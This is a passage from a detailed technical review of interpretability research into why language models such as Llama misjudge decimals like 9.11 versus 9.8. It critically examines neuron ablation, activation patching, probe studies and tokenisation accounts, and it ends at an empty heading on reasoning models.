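Later work at Transluce gives more reason to be careful about labels. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate which prompt words activate each neuron and which output tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, then cluster neurons using both. They found that neurons activated by similar words often push the output in opposite directions. Some of the 500 verse neurons may therefore make 9.8 more likely. If so, switching off the whole group would understate the effect of the ones that make 9.11 more likely.

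Even these clusters didn't always behave as their labels suggest. In one test, a prompt led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%, although the label suggests that the rate would rise. Switching off one labelled "urgent medication reminders" also lowered it to 0%, but Arora and colleagues think this cluster mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. The verse neurons could also affect decimal comparisons through a function missing from their descriptions.

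Setting the activations to zero may matter too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many prompts, because zeroing can put a network into an unnatural state. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. By that standard, 500 neurons is a large group and could include most of the neurons that some other task depends on.

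Meng and colleagues still worry about overfitting to a small set of questions. If a researcher tries several phrases on a few comparisons and keeps the one that works best, some of its success will be luck. The 1,280 questions are a much better test than a single example, but they are all very similar, with only two templates and no number that has more than two digits after the decimal point. A stronger test would fix the 500 neurons in advance and then try them on new wordings and numbers, such as 31.7 and 31.24.

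A different group of neurons might also have worked just as well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar claim about small sets of neurons linked to hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had correlations above 0.7 with other neurons, and the selection was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data. The comparison is loose because they selected those neurons using probes rather than written descriptions. Still, it would be useful to know how many other phrases produce a 21-point gain for decimals.

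### The errors that remained

With the verse neurons off, Llama still got about 307 of the 1,280 questions wrong. Several explanations are possible, and overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish between them.

The cut-off at 500 is arbitrary, so many neurons with the same function may have stayed on. Attention heads can also carry information about how to read a number, and switching off MLP neurons leaves them on. If leftover neurons are the reason, accuracy should keep rising as researchers switch off 1,000 or 2,000 of the best matches, until this damages the rest of the model too much.

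Alternatively, Llama may sometimes apply the whole-number rule independently of neurons related to verses, dates or versions. In that case, the remaining errors would persist whichever topic's neurons were switched off. Some of these errors may also be new, since the accuracy figures show only the net change. The intervention could have fixed more than 269 answers and broken some that were right before.

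Splitting the results by X would have helped test whether date readings cause errors. A month-and-day reading is impossible when X is between 13 and 20, which covers 512 of the questions. If this reading causes many of the errors, errors should be less common in that range, and switching off date neurons should make less difference there.

Day-and-month dates complicate this, since 14.11 could be read as 14 November. But 14.13 isn't a date in either order. The cleanest group is therefore the 128 questions in which X is at least 13 and Z is exactly 13.

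Bible verses have no such limit, since every number in the test corresponds to a real verse of Genesis. Neither the verse reading nor the whole-number reading gives a reason for errors to fall when X passes 12, so a sharp fall would be evidence for the date reading. A flat pattern would be evidence against it but would not rule out the other explanations.

The same data could show whether September 11 has any special effect. The test has 16 questions that include 9.11, which researchers could compare with those that include 8.11 or 10.11. The errors do seem to vary from pair to pair. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* compared two layouts and found that Llama got 8.7 and 8.12 right in both, but got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong in one. A few pairs are not enough to attribute the errors to the date, but they do show that an average over 320 pairs can hide a lot of variation between them.

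### Attempts to build on the result

The closest thing to a follow-up is also in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, which ran Monitor's code on the same model and question. It picked out eight neurons that were more active in a prompt layout where Llama failed than in one where it succeeded. It then tried to correct the answer by moving their activations towards the values from the successful layout. This failed completely, even when the activations were shifted by ten times the original difference. Most of the eight had nearly the same activation in both layouts, so there was little to correct.

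The paper's experiment differs too much from the one behind the Bible-verse result to count as a failed replication. It changed eight neurons instead of 500, and it chose them because their activity differed between layouts, so a verse neuron that was equally active in both would have been missed. The paper also describes its prompts inconsistently. The appendix gives a question beginning with "Q:" as the successful layout, but the main text reports that this layout failed every time, so it is not clear which two layouts were compared to choose the neurons.

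No one seems to have published a repeat of the 1,280-question test, on Llama or any other model. Transluce's later papers apply better methods to other problems. For instance, Arora and colleagues studied neuron circuits using state-capital questions like Lindsey and colleagues' question about Dallas. They could make Llama give the state instead of its capital in most of their examples by changing the activation of one neuron. A similar analysis of decimals might narrow the 500 verse neurons to the few that change the answer, which would make it much easier to find out what those few respond to.

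Researchers could also try the experiment with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Neuronpedia now lists sparse autoencoders for newer open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. But the experiment needs a model that still makes the mistake often enough to measure an improvement.

### Rupees in "berry"

A Monitor user found what looks like the same kind of error in a spelling question. In a comment on Transluce's launch letter, the user describes asking Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed clusters related to currency and Indian cities, probably because "Rs" is a common abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

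The wrong answer makes sense if the question is read as being about rupees, since a berry contains none. In one way this is a neater example than 9.11, because the whole-number reading explains the decimal error without any reference to dates or verses but doesn't apply to counting letters.

Still, this is a single case, and the user searched for neurons to suppress until the answer changed. Language models often miscount letters because they process tokens rather than individual characters. Llama's first answer, zero, may have been an ordinary miscount, and its later answer, two, may have been correct by chance after the intervention disturbed the network.

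Some easy checks would make the case much stronger. The user could suppress random neurons, or ask "How many ts are in butter?", which has nothing to do with rupees. Asking how many times the letter r appears in "berry" would also remove the ambiguity, without changing the network. If Llama still answered zero to these questions, rupees would probably not be the cause.

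## The same question in different prompt layouts

Llama's answer can also change when only the layout of the prompt changes. Gustavo Sandoval, a professor at New York University, studied this in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, using the model whose Bible-verse neurons Transluce had switched off. He always asked the same question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?"

The plain layout adds only "Answer:" after the question, and Llama correctly chooses 9.8. The question-and-answer layout puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the line below, and Llama answers 9.11 every time. The chat layout wraps the question in the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and Llama answers 9.11 in 95% of runs.

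None of the added text names a notation. As with the line breaks in the GPT-5 prompts, tokenisation alone can't explain the difference, because the two numbers and the characters next to them are the same in all three layouts.

"Answer:" may weakly favour the decimal reading because of its association with maths exercises. Or Llama's scores for "8" and "11" may have been so close that any small change to the prompt could reverse their order. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, so it always wrote its highest-scoring token. Suppose that D, the score of "8" minus the score of "11", is +0.1 in one layout and −0.1 in another. The model is then always right in the first and always wrong in the second, although the probability of the correct digit has only fallen from about 52.5% to 47.5%. Measuring D in each layout would show how large the effect is.

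### Copying activations between layouts

Sandoval used activation patching to find where the layouts diverge. Copying all of a layer's activations from the plain run into a failing run produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 made Llama answer 9.8. The reverse patch, from a failing run into the plain one, made it answer 9.11.

The results of patching in both directions suggest that attention in layer 10 carries something that depends on the layout and affects the answer. But the patches are hard to interpret because the prompts have different lengths. Sandoval copied activations position by position up to the end of the shorter prompt. The chat prompt opens with markers that the plain prompt lacks, so the plain run's activation for "Which" was copied onto a marker, and the later words are misaligned too.

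For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which uses patching to study how models cope with corrupted text, excludes every corruption that changes the number of tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching techniques can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and suggests that some techniques may be unreliable because they make the model behave abnormally. Sandoval takes the gibberish as a sign that whole layers are too coarse a target, but misplaced activations could also explain it.

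Even a well-aligned patch wouldn't show what the copied activations contain. One test would be to copy them from a plain prompt about a different pair, such as 4.2 and 4.7. Llama should still switch to 9.8 if the activations carry information about the layout, but probably not if they carry the numbers or the answer itself.

### The even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. According to Sandoval, patching any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads repairs the answer completely, patching 7 or fewer does nothing, and no combination of odd-numbered heads works. Sandoval concludes that even heads compare numbers and odd heads do other things.

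It would be very strange if exactly the even-numbered heads compared numbers, because a head's number is an arbitrary label. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that reordering the heads leaves the sum unchanged. In Llama 3.1, groups of four heads share some of their weights, but the order within each group is still arbitrary. Training should therefore not favor even-numbered heads. If 16 of the 32 heads compared numbers and their positions were random, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones is about one in 600 million. A mistake in the code that separates the heads seems more likely.

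The reported number of runs is also too small to support the claim about "any 8" heads. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 heads from 16. One appendix describes testing every subset of the even heads and every subset of the odd heads 50 times each, which would take about 6.6 million runs. Elsewhere the paper reports more than 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing, which is far too little time for millions of runs on one prompt at a time.

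The introduction contradicts the claim more directly, since it says that the repair needs all 32 heads. The eight heads that the abstract describes as 25% of the attention heads are 25% of those in layer 10, but less than 1% of the 1,024 in the whole model. The repair also depends on activations from a run that already gives the right answer, so a chatbot couldn't simply use it.

Sandoval replaced different shares of layer 10's attention pattern, in steps of 10%, and reports that the repair never worked below 60% and always worked at 60% or above. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a short notice from Sandoval's university, misdescribes this threshold as a "60% accuracy improvement".

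### A thousand runs of one prompt

Sandoval reports that the repair worked in all 1,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But these runs repeated the same question at temperature zero with a batch size of 1, so the computer processed one prompt at a time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why such repeats add almost no information. With the same input and batch size, a model's calculations normally give identical results. Answers at temperature zero vary mainly because a busy server processes different numbers of requests together. The thousand runs therefore mostly repeat one result, and the confidence interval doesn't apply to other questions or wordings.

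The 95% error rate in the chat layout is puzzling for the same reason. With these settings, a single prompt should fail either always or never, and an appendix gives the chat failure rate as 100%. A comparison of six models also lists error rates such as 5%, 85% and 95% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The paper does not explain where these figures come from, so they are weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

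The paper's conflicting accounts of the "Q:" layout also leave it unclear which prompt worked. As printed, the successful and failed versions differ only in whether "A:" is on the same line as the question or on the next one. Either that line break reverses the answer or one of the labels is wrong. The line break is possibly the cause, since the forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* describes a large effect of line breaks on a GPT-5 model, but that would be a different finding from the paper's.

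The paper does not seem to have been revised since August 2025, and apparently no one has published a replication. Its link to the saved activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". Repeating the experiments should take little effort, since the model is open and the original runs reportedly took less than five hours. A replication would need only a list of number pairs in both orders and the exact text of every prompt.

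### Layout features and number features

Sandoval attributes the error to competition between features that respond to the layout and features that process the numbers. For evidence, Sandoval used sparse autoencoders to list the 20 most active features in a layout that worked and in one that failed. The two lists shared only 2 features at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10 and between 8 and 16 at the four later layers in the paper's table.

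The model therefore seems to use many of the same features in both layouts, but at different strengths. In the failing layout, two shared features at layer 13 were 1.5 to 1.6 times as strong, while one feature at layer 29 that Sandoval associates with correct reasoning was about a third as strong. A separate search for the connections behind each answer found the same main connections in both cases. This fits the idea that the layout changes the balance among shared features rather than switching on a separate faulty circuit.

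The feature labels are less convincing. The paper describes the two stronger features at layer 13 as numerical, but its list for layer 10 labels the same two index numbers "Q&A detector" and "Question prefix". Sandoval's autoencoders come from Llama Scope, a public collection with separate autoencoders for each layer, so the same index number at two layers normally refers to unrelated features. The layer 10 labels therefore either contradict the paper's explanation or don't apply to the layer 13 features. Sandoval acknowledges that the effect of each feature still needs testing.

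None of the labels on the 20 features mentions dates, verses or software versions. The proposed explanation is therefore that the layout interferes with the comparison of the numbers, whatever the model takes them to stand for. This is an alternative to the competing-readings hypothesis, unless the layout works by strengthening one reading. Researchers could check this by switching off the Bible-verse neurons separately in each layout. If the layout strengthens the verse reading, switching them off should raise D much more in the layouts where the model fails than in the plain one.

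### Five pairs of numbers

Sandoval also tried the patch on five pairs of numbers and reports success on four, or 80%. However, Llama made the mistake on only two of the pairs, and the patch corrected one. The other three pairs counted as successes although there was nothing to correct, so a fairer success rate is one in two.

Sandoval suggests that tokenisation may have made the repair fail on 10.9 and 10.11. This is doubtful, because 10 is a single token for Llama 3 models, just as 9 is.

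The pairs are more useful for testing the readings. The table shows which readings would give a wrong answer on four of the pairs. Llama also answered the fifth pair correctly.

| Pair | Version | Date, in either order | Bible verse | Whole-number reading | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, then repaired |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, not repaired |
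| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Wrong | No such date | Wrong, but only in one book | Wrong | Right |

Every reading except the decimal one puts 8.12 above 8.7, yet Llama correctly chose 8.7. The whole-number and version readings also put 7.85 above 7.9, but Llama correctly chose 7.9. The date reading does not apply to 7.85, since neither a month nor a day can be 85. A verse reading is possible but unlikely, because the only seventh chapter in the Bible with a verse 85 is in the Book of Numbers.

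So no single misreading decides Llama's answers. This is consistent with the competing-readings hypothesis, because a wrong reading may favour the wrong answer without outweighing the right reading. But if the hypothesis fits both right and wrong answers, Llama's answer on any one pair can't test it. D would be a better measure. If a wrong reading is competing on 8.7 and 8.12, D should be smaller for that pair than for 8.7 and 8.2, where all the readings agree.

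The results on these pairs are also evidence against two simpler explanations. If Llama had trouble comparing decimals that are close together, it should have failed on 7.85 and 7.9, which differ by only 0.05. Instead it failed on pairs that differ by 0.69 and 0.79. If it chose the longer number each time, it would have failed on all four pairs.

A preference for the second number is harder to rule out. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found an extreme form of it in two other small models. The second number is the wrong answer in the first three rows of the table and the right answer in the last row, so such a preference fits every row except 8.7 and 8.12. Sandoval reports no results with the numbers in reverse order.

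Both errors also involve .11. This could easily be a coincidence in so few pairs, but it would be simple to check with 8.7 and 8.11, or 9.8 and 9.12. If errors appeared in other pairs with .11 but not in pairs with .12, the cause might be specific to the .11 token. A general misreading of decimals should affect both.

### How six models compare whole numbers

Sandoval leaves open whether other models divide the work between their heads as Llama supposedly does. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts that compare numbers in six models, four of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. They asked 1,000 questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and checked whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher score. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 98.1% right, and the other five models got 99.7% or 99.8%.

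To find the heads responsible, they paired each question with a copy in which the two numbers were swapped. The swap reverses the answer but keeps the layout the same, so it avoids the alignment problem in Sandoval's experiment. They then patched one head at a time at the last position and measured how much of the difference in score each patch recovered.

| Model | Strongest head | Difference recovered | Next strongest head |
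|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Layer 15, head 4 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Layer 25, head 8 | 8% | 7% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads seem to write the answer into the model's running sum. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variation, "Yes" and "No" questions overlapped before layer 24 but formed separate groups after it. Pushing either head's output along its main direction shifted the score steadily and often reversed the answer. Both heads received their strongest input from head 12 in layer 20. The other Qwen models had a similar arrangement, although the layers and the number of important heads differed.

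Llama 3 and Gemma 2 worked differently. In Llama 3, the two groups were already separate by layer 13, before its strongest head, which is in layer 15. In Gemma 2, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison across many components and that their strongest heads mainly pass on a signal that already exists.

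The head scores support this better for Gemma 2 than for Llama 3, because Llama 3's strongest head stands out more clearly from its second strongest than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The plots could also miss an answer that a Qwen model represents at an earlier layer, in a direction they don't include. The evidence that the families differ is fairly good, but the contrast may be less sharp than the paper suggests.

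Tokenisation probably doesn't explain the difference. Qwen and Gemma models split whole numbers into single digits, whereas Llama 3 groups up to three digits into one token. If this determined how a model compares numbers, Gemma 2 should behave like the Qwen models, but it behaves more like Llama 3.

The results don't support the claim about even-numbered heads. The two strongest heads in Qwen2.5-3B are numbers 5 and 7. Of the ten strongest in Llama 3, five are even-numbered and five are odd-numbered, and none is in layer 10. This test isn't a replication of Sandoval's experiment, because it used a slightly older model and whole numbers.

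Qwen2.5-7B got 99.7% of the whole-number questions right, so the mistake that its chat version made on 9.11 in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* probably didn't come from trouble comparing whole numbers. Bhardia and colleagues didn't test decimals, but the heads they found may also process 9.8 and 9.11. Patching the same heads on decimal questions would show whether they contribute to the wrong answer.

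If model families compare even four-digit whole numbers in different ways, a decimal error traced to particular heads or neurons in Llama may not have the same source in Qwen or Gemma. Competing readings could still explain the error across models, with different components carrying the readings in each one. Showing this would require evidence from several families, and the only experiment so far that switches off neurons for verses, dates and versions used one Llama model.

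Some models may also make similar mistakes for unrelated reasons. In *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Singhvi asked Gemma 2 2B whether one decimal was greater than another. When the decimals had different lengths, the model was right on 100% of the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" but only 15% of those whose correct answer was "No". When they had equal lengths, the figures were 100% and 5%.

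When the two decimals are the same length, the decimal, version and whole-number readings all give the same order, so a misreading can't explain those errors. The model said "Yes" to almost every question. This was a personal project of about 15 hours, and it covers one small model. The model's overall score on decimals of different lengths works out at 58%, close to the 55% that Llama scored in Transluce's test, and a reader couldn't tell from that score alone that the cause was a bias towards "Yes".

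## Digit strings treated as text and as quantities

Whole numbers can be ambiguous too. In "911 tonnes" the digits give a quantity, but in "dial 911" they are only a label. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested whether language models distinguish these two uses. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a million questions per model. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

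### Two measures of distance

If a model treats numbers as text, its ratings should depend on how many characters differ. The standard measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Write a′ for the string a without its first character. Then:

- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
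- If the first characters match, d(a, b) = d(a′, b′).
- Otherwise, d(a, b) = 1 + the smallest of d(a′, b), d(a, b′) and d(a′, b′).

For quantities, Marjieh and colleagues used a logarithmic distance from psychology:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln(x + ε) − ln(y + ε)|)

Here ε is 0.0001, which keeps the logarithm defined at zero. For numbers well above zero, the formula is nearly equal to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. So 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, but 500 and 510 are only 0.02 apart. People also distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. The plain difference between the numbers fitted the models' ratings less well than this formula did.

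The two measures can disagree about which number is closer to 331:

| Compared with 331 | Digits that change | Edit distance | Number distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 1 − 231/331 ≈ 0.30 |
| 357 | 3 to 5, 1 to 7 | 2 | 1 − 331/357 ≈ 0.07 |

As text, 231 is closer. As a quantity, 357 is much closer.

### What the ratings followed

Marjieh and colleagues converted both distances into similarities and fitted the ratings with a regression:

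rating = α + β × text similarity + γ × number similarity

They then repeated the experiment with each number inside a label from the programming language Python, either int(331) or str(331). In Python, int() turns something into a whole number and str() turns it into text, so adding 1 and 2 gives 3 as whole numbers but 12 as text. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six models.

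| Prompt | Both measures | Number distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | .726 | .61 | .21 |
| int() | .72 | .65 | .16 |
| str() | .62 | .41 | .31 |

The separate figures add up to more than the combined one because numbers close in size often share digits, so the two measures overlap. Edit distance's contribution is better measured by how much it adds to number distance, which is about 12 percentage points without a label, 8 with int() and 21 with str(). The labels therefore shift the balance in the expected direction, but both measures still contribute with either label.

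Size still mattered under str(), which isn't very surprising because the prompt still called the items "numbers". The text component under int() is more informative, since nothing in that prompt suggests comparing characters. These ratings aren't mistakes, though, because "similar" is vague, and a person might also say that 331 and 231 look alike. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o how close the numbers were, its ratings moved towards the int() pattern, but edit distance still had a slight effect.

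The text component grew when the numbers were harder to interpret. In base 4, edit distance alone explained about 37% of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, and number distance alone explained 34%. In base 10, they explained 11% and 78%. A model that can't easily work out a number's value may rely more on its characters. However, numbers up to 999 can have five digits in base 4, so the tokeniser probably splits many of them, which could also have changed the ratings.

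A later experiment used labels that are closer to everyday ambiguity. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate pairs from 1525 to 2524, calling them "numbers" in one prompt and "years" in the other. Logarithmic distance fitted the ratings of numbers best in most models. For years, edit distance gained weight, but the best fit in most models came from a third measure, based on how far each year lies from 2025. For two past years i and j, it is:

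d(i, j) = |ln(2025 − i) − ln(2025 − j)|

By this measure, 1925 and 1975 are 0.69 apart, while 1525 and 1575 are 0.11 apart, though both pairs are separated by fifty years. So a single word changed how the models related the same digits to one another. Li and colleagues also found neurons that were consistently more active when the label was "Year" than when it was "Number". These made up roughly 1% or 2% of the MLP neurons in most of the open models. The researchers didn't switch these neurons off, so their effect on the ratings is unknown.

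*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) suggests how context could have this effect. The study compared activations for the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks, using sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics. In Qwen2.5-Math, activations for different tasks mostly lay along different directions, but the numbers kept similar positions relative to one another. A model could therefore store the same digit in several forms and use the one that suits the context. But all of these tasks treat the digits as numbers, so the study doesn't show that verse numbers or version numbers have their own directions.

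### Both distances inside Llama

Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose verse neurons Transluce switched off. One probe learned to predict edit distance and the other number distance. Both used activations from layer 25 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating.

The number probe's predictions had a correlation of .917 with the true number distance. The text probe was less accurate, with a correlation of .650 with the true edit distance. The two distances have a correlation of .266 with each other, so even a perfect number probe's predictions would correlate that much with edit distance. The number probe's correlation with edit distance was only a little higher, at .393. The text probe's correlation with number distance was .527, so it was much further from isolating a purely textual signal.

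Llama's activations therefore contain information about both distances just before it answers. The probes don't show that the model uses either one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that, with mixed notation, a model can encode the sizes of numbers and still rank them wrongly.

### The test-tube task

Similarity ratings have no correct answer, so Marjieh and colleagues also wrote a task that has one. The model must choose which of two test tubes is more similar to a required concentration of a compound. If the required concentration is 331 parts per million (ppm) and the tubes are at 231 ppm and 357 ppm, the correct choice is 357 ppm because it is numerically closer.

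Each set of three numbers has a target, a correct option and a wrong, text-like option. The wrong option copies the target but lowers its first digit by 1, while the correct option keeps the first digit and changes the rest. The correct option is therefore always closer in value, but the wrong one shares more digits with the target. The table shows how often the two Llama models, which did worst, and GPT-4o, which did best, chose the wrong tube.

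| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o's 0.02% error rate amounts to two or three wrong answers, since each of the 6,474 different three-digit sets was tested in both orders. Edit distance alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, yet GPT-4o almost never made the text-like choice here. A model whose similarity ratings depend strongly on edit distance doesn't necessarily make errors when the task makes clear that the numbers are quantities.

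The result for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. A model that chose at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of 47% could mean that it was choosing mostly at random on five-digit numbers. The text-like option is also always the smaller number, because only its first digit has been lowered. A model that tended to choose lower concentrations would therefore appear to be comparing text. Raising the first digit in half of the sets would fix this.

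Another useful control would replace 231 with 228, which is about as far from 331 but shares no digits with it. If Llama chose 228 as often as 231, shared digits would not be the reason for its errors.

Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model may first classify a string of digits by type and then apply operations that match, but they leave it to future work to test whether this causes numerical errors. They also didn't try to switch a model from one type to the other by changing its activations.

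The connection to the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.8 is looser still. Edit distance is symmetric, so it can't show which number is larger. Alphabetical sorting would give the right answer, because the first characters that differ are 8 and 1. Treating the numbers as plain text therefore doesn't explain the error. The model would need a reading that puts 9.11 after 9.8, such as reading them as version numbers or dates, or comparing 11 and 8 as whole numbers. The experiments do support the more general idea that a model can hold two interpretations of the same digits at once, with context changing their relative weight.

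In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models, which convert text to vectors, on measurements that included decimals. In 19 of the models, similarity between measurements followed shared characters more closely than size. Two popular models placed 2.5 kilograms nearer to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms. However, developers train embedding models to judge how similar texts are, so the models may rely on characters more than a chatbot does.

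### Numbers stored digit by digit

A model could also treat 331 and 231 as similar because it stores numbers digit by digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Amit Levy and Mor Geva argue for this explanation, starting from the errors models make when adding numbers.

In a test of 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. A model that added approximate quantities should mostly produce answers that are off by small amounts instead.

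To find the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva used probes that place each digit t on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The probes represented each digit as a point on a circle, where 9 is next to 0 and adding 5 moves a digit to the opposite side. By reading each digit separately, they recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that treated the number as a single value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Probes using most bases other than 10 also did badly, with accuracy typically no higher than 20%.

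They then tested whether the model uses these digits. While Llama processed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should make the answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. In about half of cases, the answer was exact or close. This is stronger evidence than the probes for edit distance, because changing the digits changed the answer. The many failures suggest that the model may store the number in other ways too, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

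Storing digits separately and comparing numbers as text usually produce the same similarities for numbers of the same length, but can produce different ones when the lengths differ. The edit distance between 12 and 123 is 1, because the only change is adding a 3. But if a model compares hundreds with hundreds, tens with tens and units with units, all three places differ. Marjieh and colleagues' ratings already include such pairs, so reanalyzing them could show which explanation fits better.

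*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* cites digit-by-digit storage as an explanation for the 9.11 mistake, but Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers. Storing the digits separately could lead to either answer. If the model lines up the digits from the decimal point, it compares 1 tenth with 8 tenths and answers correctly. If it lines them up from the right, as in whole numbers, it compares 11 with 08 and answers wrongly. Something must still cause the wrong alignment, and a competing reading could be that cause. Random errors in single digits wouldn't explain the mistake, because Llama makes it every time in some prompt layouts.

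### How the tokeniser splits a number

According to the tokenisation account in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, the model misaligns the two numbers because it compares the token "11" with the other number's final token.

There is good evidence that token boundaries affect arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenisers cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the groups look like this:

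- 830 | 208 | 0
- 352 | 945 | 6
- 118 | 315 | 36

The digit groups in the answer don't line up with those in the numbers being added. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the groups start from the right. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well, so the improvement didn't depend on commas being familiar.

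The errors also followed the token boundaries. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of the ungrouped sums right. In nearly all the rest, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which begins the second token.

Some of this persists in newer models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits. Many of its errors came from shifting one number sideways relative to the other. But splitting numbers into single digits is not a simple fix, because models that receive every digit separately made more of these alignment errors overall.

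Comparing 9.11 with 9.8 is also an alignment problem, since the token "11" stands for hundredths and "8" for tenths. But token alignment doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B also reasoned that 11 is greater than 8, because its tokeniser separates the digits. The model must have combined the two 1s itself.

Llama's results are also a problem for the account. In all five pairs in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, the smaller decimal ends in the larger token, as with 3.25 and 3.4, where 25 is larger than 4. Yet Llama answered three of the five correctly.

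Marjieh and colleagues chose the range from 0 to 999 so that token boundaries wouldn't affect their results. If 331 and 231 are each a single token, they share no tokens, so a model can't rate them as similar by matching pieces. It must have learned from its training text that they are related, so the text-like ratings can't come from how the tokeniser splits the numbers.

The control probably doesn't cover all six models, because Singh and Strouse list Mistral's tokeniser as splitting numbers into single digits, and Mixtral is a Mistral model. It also doesn't cover the five-digit test-tube task, where 25337 becomes "253" and "37", and the text-like option, 15337, also ends in "37". The matching token may partly explain why errors were more common with five digits.

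The accounts explain different observations:

| Observation | Text and quantity combined | Digit-by-digit storage | Token boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token numbers with shared digits get higher similarity ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
| The labels int() and str() change the ratings | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Wrong sums often differ from the right one in a single digit | Partly | Yes | No |
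| Regrouping digits with commas improves addition | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B calls 9.11 larger than 9.8 | No | Only if it aligns the digits wrongly | No |

These explanations are compatible. A tokeniser could make "11" easy to treat as a whole number, digit-by-digit storage could leave it unclear which digits to line up, and the context could then make a wrong reading more likely. To separate the effects, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they use single-digit or three-digit tokens, and test both on decimals with and without a cue such as "metres" or "software version".

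### Reasoning models

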